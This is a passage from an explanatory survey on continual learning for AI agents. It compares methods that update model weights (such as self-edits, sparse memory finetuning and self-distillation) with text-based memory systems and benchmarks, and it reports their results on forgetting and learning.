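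The SEAL paper also tested successive updates. The model received eight passages in sequence, wrote a self-edit for each and trained on it. After every update, it answered questions on all the passages so far. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, so this result is a baseline rather than a final judgment on the approach. But an agent that learned one lesson a day would reach eight updates in just over a week.

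In another experiment, the self-edit was a choice of training settings. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion weights, had to solve small grid puzzles from a few examples. It solved none with the examples in its context window. SEAL then trained it to choose how to rotate and resize the examples and how fast to learn from them. This raised the share of weight updates that led to the right answer from 20% to 72.5%. However, the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had selected them because the model could solve them after a well-chosen update.

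The method takes a lot of compute to train. Scoring one self-edit means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 such trials took about six hours on two high-end processors. The method also needs a quiz for every passage, and an engineer who mentions the `--drain-first` flag won't usually provide one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the text is still in its context.

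### Changing only the weights that a fact uses

SEAL's adapters, like any others, also affect unrelated answers. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to confine each update to the few weights that a fact needs. Working at Meta, they used a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces part of one ordinary layer. This memory layer is a table of one million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For each word fragment, the model searches the table four times, picks the 32 best-matching slots in each search, and mixes their contents into its calculation.

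It isn't enough to train whichever slots a text happens to use. Some of them serve general purposes such as grammar, and when Lin and colleagues trained all of them the model still forgot a lot. They therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

score of slot i = (share of this batch's lookups that go to slot i) × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

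A batch is the set of examples in one training step. N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. If 999 background batches use a slot, the logarithm is about 0.001 and the slot's score is close to zero. If nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6. The program trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

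In the main test, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. A single sentence is very little to train on, so they filled each batch with 64 paraphrases of the same fact. To measure forgetting, they then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and scored how much its answers overlapped with the reference answers. The score fell by 89% after full finetuning, which changes every weight, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. In a separate test on 1,824 paragraph-sized chunks of encyclopedia text, with one training step per chunk, the model learned about equally well with all three methods and again forgot much less with sparse memory finetuning.

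These percentages probably exaggerate the advantage. The model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions before this training, so even a small drop is a large percentage. Lin and colleagues also chose the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that worked best for each method, and the one that made LoRA and full finetuning learn most also made them forget most. With an optimiser that caused less forgetting, LoRA's NaturalQuestions score fell by about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09, while it reached 0.58 on the new facts. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts, so it still does better, but by less than the 71% and 11% figures suggest.

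The researchers found that a fact occupies few slots in the table. For example, one fact was that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. The question and all the training paraphrases had 169 slots in common, and changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of training, which few models do. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to finished models and reports minimal forgetting, while full finetuning severely damaged their reasoning. A follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), reports weaker results for the method on multiple-choice medical questions. Full finetuning brought a Qwen model to 39.8% and LoRA to 39.0%, while two versions with an added memory layer and the TF-IDF ranking reached 34.6% and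 36.9%. Scores on general trivia fell by 9.3 percentage points with full finetuning and about 6 with LoRA, but by roughly one point or less with the added memory layers. The models with added layers forgot less but also learned less, which may mean that Lin and colleagues' better result depends on building the memory layer in from the beginning.

### Keeping the model's answers close to its old ones

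Another line of work looks at where the answers a model trains on come from. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which researchers call "on-policy" training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights. They taught each copy of the model one task, which was mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned equally well. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but dropped with supervised finetuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

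Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and the new model give to each possible answer y:

KL = sum over y of p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

Suppose a deployment command works equally well with its flag before or after the service name, and the old model writes each version half the time. If all the demonstrations put the flag first, imitation might train the model to put it first 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.51 from the old model. Reinforcement learning rewards both versions, so the model might put the flag first only 60% of the time, a divergence of 0.02. Both models get every command right, but the one trained by imitation has moved much further from the old model.

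Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot on everything else. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, where they could run many controlled trials, and 71% in the language models. They also trained the small network to imitate labels that they had calculated to be correct and as close as possible to its old outputs. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the model close to its old outputs, which other training methods can also do.

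But reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces occasionally. A model that has never seen `--drain-first` will almost never type it, so training has no success to reward. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score each attempt. Both restrictions are serious for an agent that must learn a firm's private facts from an occasional remark.

### Training on company documents, then repairing the damage

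Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the experiment closest to a firm's actual situation. The AI company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. Before this training, the model scored 18% on a quiz about the documents, presumably by guessing, and 85% on IF-eval, a standard test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions.

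Training on the documents alone raised the score on the company quiz to 43% but cut the score on IF-eval, which tests instruction following, from 85% to 45%. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing in data like the data the model was originally trained on. Thinking Machines didn't have Qwen3's original training data, so it had the model answer a broad set of chat prompts and used those answers. A mix of 70% documents and 30% chat gave 36% on the quiz and 79% on IF-eval. No mix kept the IF-eval score at 85%. LoRA didn't help either, because the model learned less and still got somewhat worse at following instructions.

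The company then repaired the model in a separate phase, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

1. The changed model answers ordinary chat prompts.
2. The original model works out, for each word of those answers, how likely it would have been to write that word itself.
3. Training makes the changed model less likely to write words that the original finds improbable.

This is on-policy distillation. It trains the new model to copy the old model's behaviour, but only in situations that arise from the new model's own output. It gives a correction at every word, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer. Afterwards the model scored 83% on IF-eval. Its quiz score also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this phase used no company documents. The first phase had probably stored some knowledge that the damaged model couldn't use in its answers.

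Thinking Machines, which sells a training service, presents the result as a route to continual learning, in which a developer would alternate between learning and repair for as long as the model is in use. But it ran only one cycle, and it repaired the model that had dropped to 79%, which had only six points to recover, rather than the one that had dropped to 45%. The repaired assistant still got most of the quiz wrong. The repair step does appear to be useful beyond this small test, since Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the developers of GLM-5, a large open model, as solving the same problem between successive stages of reinforcement learning.

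### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

It would be better to avoid the damage in the first place. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy without a score for each attempt, by making use of in-context learning. One model plays two parts. The student sees only the task. The teacher sees the task together with an expert's solution, and the prompt asks it to answer in its own way. The student writes an answer, and training shifts its probabilities towards those the teacher would have given at each word. In the simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

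loss = average over the student's answers of log(p(answer | task) / p(answer | task, demonstration))

It is zero when the student behaves exactly the same without the demonstration as the teacher does with it. In effect, the method moves a lesson from the context window into the weights.

The teacher has to be competent and stay close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both on a tool-use task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own, and all of them when it acted as the teacher and was given a demonstration. Each demonstration was a solution to the same example, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found sound reasoning in every one, so it wasn't simply copying. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised finetuning.

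They then trained the model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in separate runs. Each cell of the table gives the score on the new skill, then the average on six general benchmarks, both in percent. The third row adds Thinking Machines' repair step to ordinary finetuning.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
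| Supervised finetuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Finetuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The model learned more from self-distillation than from finetuning on every skill, and its average score on the general benchmarks fell by at most one point, though some individual scores fell further. Finetuning on chemistry cut its IF-eval score from 74.3% to 35.3%, much as training on company documents had done to Qwen3-8B, and self-distillation cut it to 66.8%. The repair step recovered only part of what the model had lost in finetuning, which suggests that Thinking Machines' recovery was nearly complete partly because the initial damage was mild.

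When a single model learned the three skills in sequence, self-distillation let it keep the earlier skills as it learned new ones. With supervised finetuning, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved to the next.

The researchers also tested new facts, using encyclopedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ends. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions with answers for each article. The untrained model got none of the test questions right. Training on the articles' plain text produced 9% fully correct answers, in line with the poor result for plain text in the SEAL experiment. Finetuning on the questions and answers produced 80%, and self-distillation 89%. The gap was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. Finetuning got 80% of these right and self-distillation 98%, so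 the self-distilled model could use the new facts for more than repeating memorized answers.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised finetuning because the student must write an answer at every step. The student also sometimes picked up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. The method depends heavily on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry task, it did worse than supervised finetuning with a three-billion-weight model, four points better with a seven-billion-weight model and seven points better with a fourteen-billion-weight model. If that trend continues, the method should suit today's much larger models. Progress in using text in context, which Amodei offers as an alternative to learning in weights, would then also make learning in weights easier.

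### Why these updates do less damage

Sparse memory finetuning is based on the idea that an update causes less forgetting if it changes fewer weights, and the on-policy methods on the idea that it causes less if the model's outputs stay close to the old ones. The second idea has better evidence. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, the total size of the weight change accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting, and more refined measures of that change for 58%, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs accounted for 96%. Self-distillation can change every weight in the model and still causes little forgetting.

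Other researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning seems to change only a small share of a model's weights, which would favour the other explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. Models usually train in a number format with few digits, which rounds away very small changes to a weight. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was identical and the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

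*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a further hint that keeping weight changes small doesn't guarantee that a model will remember what it learned earlier. A compressed model file stores each weight rounded to one of a few values, and this method lets a weight move only within the range that rounds to the same stored value. After four successive updates, the file was bit-for-bit unchanged across 1.4 billion weights, but the model kept only 31% of its recall on the first task. The experiment had no unrestricted model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the restriction helped or hurt.

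Sparse memory finetuning can be explained the same way. When Lin and colleagues trained the same number of slots but chose them by raw frequency of use, the model learned about as much but forgot more, so the extra forgetting came from which slots were trained. A changed slot affects an answer only if the model looks that slot up, so changing slots that ordinary text rarely uses will leave most other answers as they were.

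Training can keep a model only so close to its original outputs when the lesson is a fact. A team's habit can be one of several acceptable ways to write code, so the model may be able to adopt it with a small shift. But learning the flag means raising the probability of a particular word from almost zero to almost one. Any method that does this must change the model's output on that question, and can at best leave other answers unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge.

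Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) addresses the problem through the design of the model, which it treats as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own stream of information and update frequency. Its "continuum memory system" replaces the division into short-term and long-term memory with a range of update speeds. One block of weights might change every few hundred words and another every few million, so a passing detail could fade from the fast block without disturbing the slow one. The researchers regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to give something up to make room. Their design can influence what the network gives up and when, but it can't remove the limit on capacity.

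### Longer sequences of updates

*RING* (2026) describes a system that keeps new memories in separate weights, and tests it on far more material, with 20,000 to 100,000 documents fed into a model in sequence. As the number of documents grew, the accuracy of full finetuning fell from about 27% to about 12%, and LoRA's accuracy also fell noticeably, while RING stayed above 30%. Mixing in old material helped the other methods, but RING still led with over 33%. RING's accuracy is stable but low, and it isn't ready to replace a searchable folder because it still gets about two in three questions wrong.

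The RING experiments also suggest that a model can store a fact without being able to use it. The model correctly answered about 20% of questions on documents it had memorised well after supervised finetuning, and more than 32% after a further round of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' quiz score had risen similarly during the repair phase. A low score after a weight update may therefore understate what the weights contain.

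Researchers in a neighbouring field, knowledge editing, make small calculated changes to the weights that hold a particular fact. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports a test of 10,000 such edits on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The leading methods performed worse making the edits one after another than making them all in one batch. An agent's lessons arrive one after another, so results from a single large training run probably overstate how well a method would work for agents. A developer could save up lessons and train on them together, but the agent would need somewhere to keep them in the meantime, most obviously a text file.

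The most encouraging result concerns shared updates. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six models trained further on web text from after their cutoff dates. The models learned new facts, and five of the six also got better at questions about the period before the cutoff. Earlier studies usually trained a model on a series of unrelated datasets, whereas successive snapshots of the web repeat many of the same pages, so a realistic update already includes a good deal of replay of older data. This is good news for a company that refreshes its main model every few months, but it is less relevant to the billing team, whose session logs contain hardly any of what the model learned from the web.

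### What these tests leave open

Most of the models in these experiments have between one and eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Weight updates might work better in larger models, as self-distillation did, but Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their law of forgetting holds for the largest ones.

The sequences of updates are also either short or made up of very simple lessons. SEAL made eight successive updates, self-distillation three, and Thinking Machines one. Lin and colleagues made a thousand, but each taught one trivia fact. An agent that trained every working night would make about 250 updates a year, on material of mixed quality that sometimes contradicts what came before. If each update erased 0.2% of what remained of an older skill, the loss would be too small to notice after eight updates, but about 40% of the skill would be gone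 after 250.

Most of the quizzes test facts, which are also what a memory file handles best. Lin and colleagues concede that looking facts up is the natural solution today. They say their real aim is for agents to get better at tasks such as coding, where it is hard to know what to look up, but they haven't tested that. Some of the experiments are also weaker tests of factual learning than they appear. According to *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), earlier work relied mainly on encyclopedia articles that the model had probably already read in training, so a higher score may reflect better recall of old knowledge. This objection applies to the SEAL and trivia experiments, but not to the ones that used company documents or the disasters of 2025.

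The training material was also unusually clean. Either someone had written correct demonstrations, or a strong model had turned each article into 100 questions. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed demonstrations and user conversations to future work, but an agent has little else to learn from. The billing team's reviewers left four rejections and a few short comments, and none of these experiments tried to teach a habit from so little.

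The measurements of damage also have gaps. General benchmarks can detect that a model has become worse at following instructions, but not that it has forgotten a particular convention it learned earlier, and they can easily miss unintended changes in behaviour. To detect these problems, researchers would have to follow an agent through a long series of real tasks and keep retesting its old lessons. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to this setting by using streams of long agent tasks. Its system writes strategies to an external memory immediately, so that the agent can use them on the next task, and trains the weights less often on a selection of past work.

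## Benchmarks of agents that learn by writing text

Researchers can use much the same method to test agents that keep their weights fixed and write down what they learn. They give the agent a series of related tasks and measure how much better it does when it can keep its notes from one task to the next. If agents could already learn nearly everything through text, weight updates would have little to add. So far, text memory often helps, but agents still fail to learn a lot with it, and it sometimes makes them worse.

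### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built six long tasks for *Continual Learning Bench* and asked two or three experts in each field to check that they were realistic. The tasks are fixing issues in one code repository, mapping which radio channels are in use, estimating patients' survival from clinical studies, answering questions about an unfamiliar database, playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems, with 301 in total according to the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The problems in a task share a hidden pattern that a model can't know from its training but can work out along the way.

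The database, for example, holds Amazon product reviews under obscure names. A column called `vrf` records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent answers 40 questions and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

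A strong model may do well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues report each system's gain as well as its reward. Suppose an agent with memory needs 3 queries for a question, which gives a reward of 0.8. With its memory wiped before the question it needs 12, for a reward of 0.2. The gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

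normalised gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (highest possible reward − average reward without)

If the highest possible reward is 1, the agent in the example has a normalised gain of 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. The leaderboard also gives raw totals. On one task, a GPT-5.4 agent earned 46.2 points with its memory and 19.8 without, for a gain of 26.4. The same model with a memory system called ACE gained 0.02.

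In-context learning, the simplest system, keeps the whole conversation in the context window and shortens it only if the window overflows. With the notepad, the model updates its notes at each turn and sees them at the next. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a "playbook" that it revises after every problem. Claude Code and Codex each work in one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

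The table lists the paper's results by normalised gain. Reward is scaled so that 0% is what GPT-5.4 scores without memory and 100% is the maximum. The cost covers one run through all six tasks.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
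| In-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| In-context learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| In-context learning | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
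| In-context learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory, but their results more safely support a weaker claim, that no memory system reliably beat keeping the full conversation. In-context learning did take first place, while ACE came tenth and cost the most. The advantage is less clear when comparing results for the same model. Sonnet learned more from the full conversation than from its notepad, GPT-5.4 did equally well with Mem0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. On the public leaderboard, whose figures differ a little from the paper's, GPT-5.4 gains 22.4% with Mem0 and 18.9% without it. The margins of error are also wide, up to nine points either way.

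These sequences have tens of problems, and at most 120, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do without notes after a year of billing work.

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Snorkel AI is still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks, so it is hard to judge how bad that result is. The best system clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels. It learned very little about poker, clinical studies or the code repository, although 19 issues is not many for learning a codebase.

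None of the twelve systems updates its weights, though Asawa and colleagues say they would like other researchers to contribute some that do. The benchmark shows that agents with text memory leave much unlearned, but it does not yet show that weight updates would help them learn it.

Other benchmarks vary the type of memory or the order of tasks. Shu and colleagues' AgentCL, as *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, gives agents controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, partly to test whether they can combine lessons from different tasks. *SCLATE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for text. It tested ten models over 346 rounds in two harnesses, the programs around a model that give it tools and store its notes. Every model scored higher with each kind of memory than with none. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own notes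 lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, so again the more elaborate systems were not reliably better than simple ones.

### How "dreaming" corrects notes

Newer models do better on the database task. In November 2026 Anthropic published experiments on its Claude models in *The components of agent memory*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. If the maximum is 1, both models have a normalised gain of about 53%. Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 reached 43.6% on this task in Asawa and colleagues' test. This is only a rough sign of progress, because the set-ups may differ and Anthropic has an interest in how its own products score.

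Anthropic divides an agent's memory into four layers. Session logs are the full record of what happened, and notes are what the agent chose to write down. A wiki arranges knowledge by topic on linked pages. Injected context is text an agent receives automatically at the start of each session, like the index Claude Code loads. Injected context has to be short, and a mistake in it carries over into every later task, according to Qubit's Hungarian report *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026).

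Anthropic calls consolidation in text between sessions "dreaming". The newsletter writer kenhuangus describes how Anthropic's product does this. A developer supplies a store of notes and between one and 100 past sessions. A model reads them in the background, merges duplicates, replaces entries that are outdated or contradicted by the sessions, and adds new insights. It writes the result to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged so that a person can compare them. A run usually takes from a few minutes to tens of minutes. The developer can also give the model instructions, such as an example in Anthropic's documentation to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes.

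Anthropic demonstrated this with the video game *Pokémon Red*, where the player must cross a cave called Mt. Moon from west to east. A building where the player's creatures recover is next to the western entrance. According to Qubit, Claude wrote down that this building was on the eastern side, so whenever it came out, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

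The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the session log, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

The log mattered because it was independent of the note. If the model had only reread its notes, it might not have noticed anything odd about a building on the eastern side. A firm that deletes its session logs to save space therefore loses its best way to find such errors. But Anthropic chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often dreaming finds mistakes or introduces new ones.

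An agent's text memory can fail because the agent wrote the wrong thing, because it can't find the right note, because a note is no longer true, or because text is a poor way to store the lesson. Weight updates would help with some of these failures more than others.

### Writing down the wrong things

Continual-ARC, a benchmark of small grid puzzles, shows how much the choice of notes matters. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) explains that each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the agent can reuse its old method but not its old answer. The agent starts each attempt with 16 points. It loses one point for each wrong answer or demonstration, and all 16 if it fails to solve the puzzle. An agent that remembers the method can avoid losing most of the points it lost the first time.

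Three harnesses ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on these puzzles with their memory switched on, but what they chose to keep saved almost nothing. On nearly all of the 175 returns, hermes-agent loaded its notes, but they contained general advice that didn't help with the puzzle. In 600 sessions, prime-agent never created its long-term store. When the harnesses were then told to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of what learning could have saved.

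The model and the harnesses could therefore learn through text, but they could not judge what was useful to write down. General advice is natural to write after a hard problem because it sounds widely applicable. For the billing team, this would be like a note telling the agent to read the deployment guide carefully, when the agent needs `--drain-first`.

Agents can also write too much. Anthropic compared two models over about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*. Qubit reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. Sonnet often opened a new file for each battle, object or character, and these notes soon went out of date as the game changed. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable left out what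 it could read off the screen, such as its money and position, and recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out.

Anthropic described one game for each model, which is not a statistical comparison, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Fable is also more than a year newer and probably plays better with or without notes. The gain from its ten files is unknown without a run in which Fable had no memory. The comparison does suggest that newer models choose better notes, as does an earlier one. According to qingze in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, including one of lessons from its own failures.

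Instructions can make up for some of the lack of judgement. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports that more explicit directions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment. Anthropic found that its stronger models often did better when told only that they could take notes. That doesn't fit well with Continual-ARC, where a recent model from another company had to be told exactly what to keep. The difference might come from the models, the harnesses or the tasks, so a developer would be wise to measure the gain in each case before assuming a new model takes good notes.

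### Failing to find the right note

A stored note helps only if the agent sees it. Lorica describes a harness that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but put only six entries into the context window, and chose them before it saw the puzzle. Puzzles came back 154 times when the right rule was in the store, but the rule appeared in the context window only 40 of those times. Two obvious fixes are to let the agent see the puzzle before entries are chosen, or to give it a short index of everything in the store.

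Large collections are harder because the answer may be spread over many documents. Anthropic tested whether a wiki would help, using about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 built and revised the wiki over 128 dreaming sessions, and other runs answered 25 questions. Answers from runs that could consult only the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after all 128. Qubit reports 53% for ordinary search over the original documents (IT之家 reports 54%) and 61% for search and wiki together.

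So even after 128 sessions, the wiki was a slightly worse source than the documents. Using it in addition to the documents helped, but an eight-point advantage on 25 questions is only about two questions' worth of criteria. The wiki also saved roughly 20,000 tokens per question. The documents contained about 420 million tokens, so even if the agents read each one only once, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as the reading used. A wiki of this kind therefore makes most sense for material that many people consult.

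The advantage was larger on questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, where Lorica reports that a wiki met 87% of the criteria and search alone met 73%. He recommends starting with work where search keeps falling short, because a wiki needs upkeep and can grow longer than the documents it summarises.

Agents can also retrieve notes that make their work worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds, working on several recurring families of tasks. It saved instructions that had passed a test, but an instruction from one family sometimes made it worse at another. When the agent could retrieve only instructions from the family it was working on, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same instructions in the store.

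In a repeat of the comparison on 27 pairs of task sequences in random order, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055. The shared memory was therefore no better than the one that was never updated, and possibly a little worse. This looks a lot like the interference that weight updates cause, but here sorting the notes by subject fixed it.

### Notes that are no longer true

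Outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test in which some facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that added notes but never revised them scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. The likely reason is that an agent without notes has to check the current situation, while one with an old note uses it without checking.

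Asawa and colleagues saw a related problem in the database task. Agents kept early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also divided the gain into two parts. The gain on the first problem after a change, such as the migration, measures how much useful knowledge carried over. The gain on later problems measures how quickly the agent learned what was new. Sonnet with the notepad carried over the most but adapted less well. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing with plain in-context learning or ACE.

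The overall ranking does not show one advantage of notes. Writing observations down seems to have helped Sonnet keep what was still valid when circumstances changed, though it also seems to have made Sonnet slower to learn what was new. People who maintain documentation face a similar trade-off. Rewriting a page after every surprise may lose something that took months to establish, but if the page is never rewritten, new colleagues will learn the old procedure.

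Dreaming can remove stale notes only when the logs contain evidence against them. If another team renames the deployment flag over the weekend, nothing in the billing agent's logs will show it until a release fails on Monday. Rereading everything also costs money, so Anthropic's researchers suggest checking a note more often if it is likely to go out of date or if the agent uses it a lot. Bronsdon cites a survey of 435 papers that found less work on correcting or discarding memories than on collecting and retrieving them.

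### Limits of text itself

Even when an agent writes the right note, keeps it current and finds it in time, the note takes up space in the context window and competes with everything else there. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* measured a similar effect by gradually adding tools, skill files and specialist helper agents to a harness. Agents got worse at tasks they could previously do, by 34.7% in the largest case, although their weights hadn't changed. Tools and helpers aren't memory files, but the model also learns about them through text, and an agent that keeps adding to its own instructions might get worse in the same way.

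Agents may also do less of their own checking when they have notes to follow. On Continual-ARC at low effort, hermes-agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on and 15.4 times with it off. It solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 returns where it retrieved something that named the puzzle, and on 81% of the other 129 returns. Part of that gap may be because agents write more about hard puzzles, which they would be more likely to fail anyway. The drop in running code is harder to explain this way, since both code-run figures cover the whole sequence.

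Files can lose facts when several agents edit them at once. In a contract analysis that Lorica describes, agents updating one shared table kept only 41 of the 57 facts the analysis needed. They kept all 57 when each contract had its own page and the terms were copied word for word. Programmers solved this problem for databases long ago, so it is only weak evidence against storing memory as text.

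These benchmarks hardly test what Patel considers the most important weakness of text, that it can't carry tacit knowledge. An agent can describe in one sentence how a database stores prices, and it can save the method for a grid puzzle as a program. Poker and clinical studies may require knowledge that is harder to state, and the best system on Continual Learning Bench learned almost nothing from either. But that system had the full conversation in its context window, so a bad summary didn't cause the failure. In the clinical studies, the agents seem to have followed chance correlations and missed the pattern that experts had judged learnable. Training on the same record might reproduce the same mistake. A better test of Patel's claim would give an agent a few dozen edits by a good reviewer and measure whether its later work needed fewer edits.

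### Which failures would weight updates cure?

Learning in weights would help most with retrieval, since the agent would not have to find a note. But the problem Cheng and colleagues describe would remain, because an adapter trained on one kind of task also affects others. A developer could train a separate adapter for each kind, but selecting the right one would again be a retrieval problem.

Stale knowledge would probably be harder to fix in weights. Claude's mistake about Mt. Moon was in a sentence that a model could compare with the log and rewrite. Correcting the same belief in the weights would take another round of training, and the developers would still want the log to work out the correction.

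Poor judgement about what to learn would also affect learning in weights. If the researchers had trained GPT-6 Luna on hermes-agent's notes, they would have trained it on general advice. But training can improve the judgement itself, as Letta proposes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to use files as memory. In one of its four practice environments, an agent makes a series of purchases for a customer over six sessions. The environment erases the conversation after each session, so the agent can satisfy the customer's earlier requirements only if it has saved them. If this training works outside the practice environments, it will make memory files more useful.

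In these experiments, the strongest argument for training an agent's weights comes from problems the agent hasn't seen before. A saved program reduces the work of solving a puzzle again, but Lorica observes that it doesn't necessarily make the agent better at unfamiliar ones. In an experiment he reports, with two users sharing one learner, training with guidance from a stronger model raised a nine-billion-parameter model's success on unseen puzzles from about 18% to 62%. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, which the model might also have learned from a page of instructions.

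## Direct comparisons of text memory and weight updates

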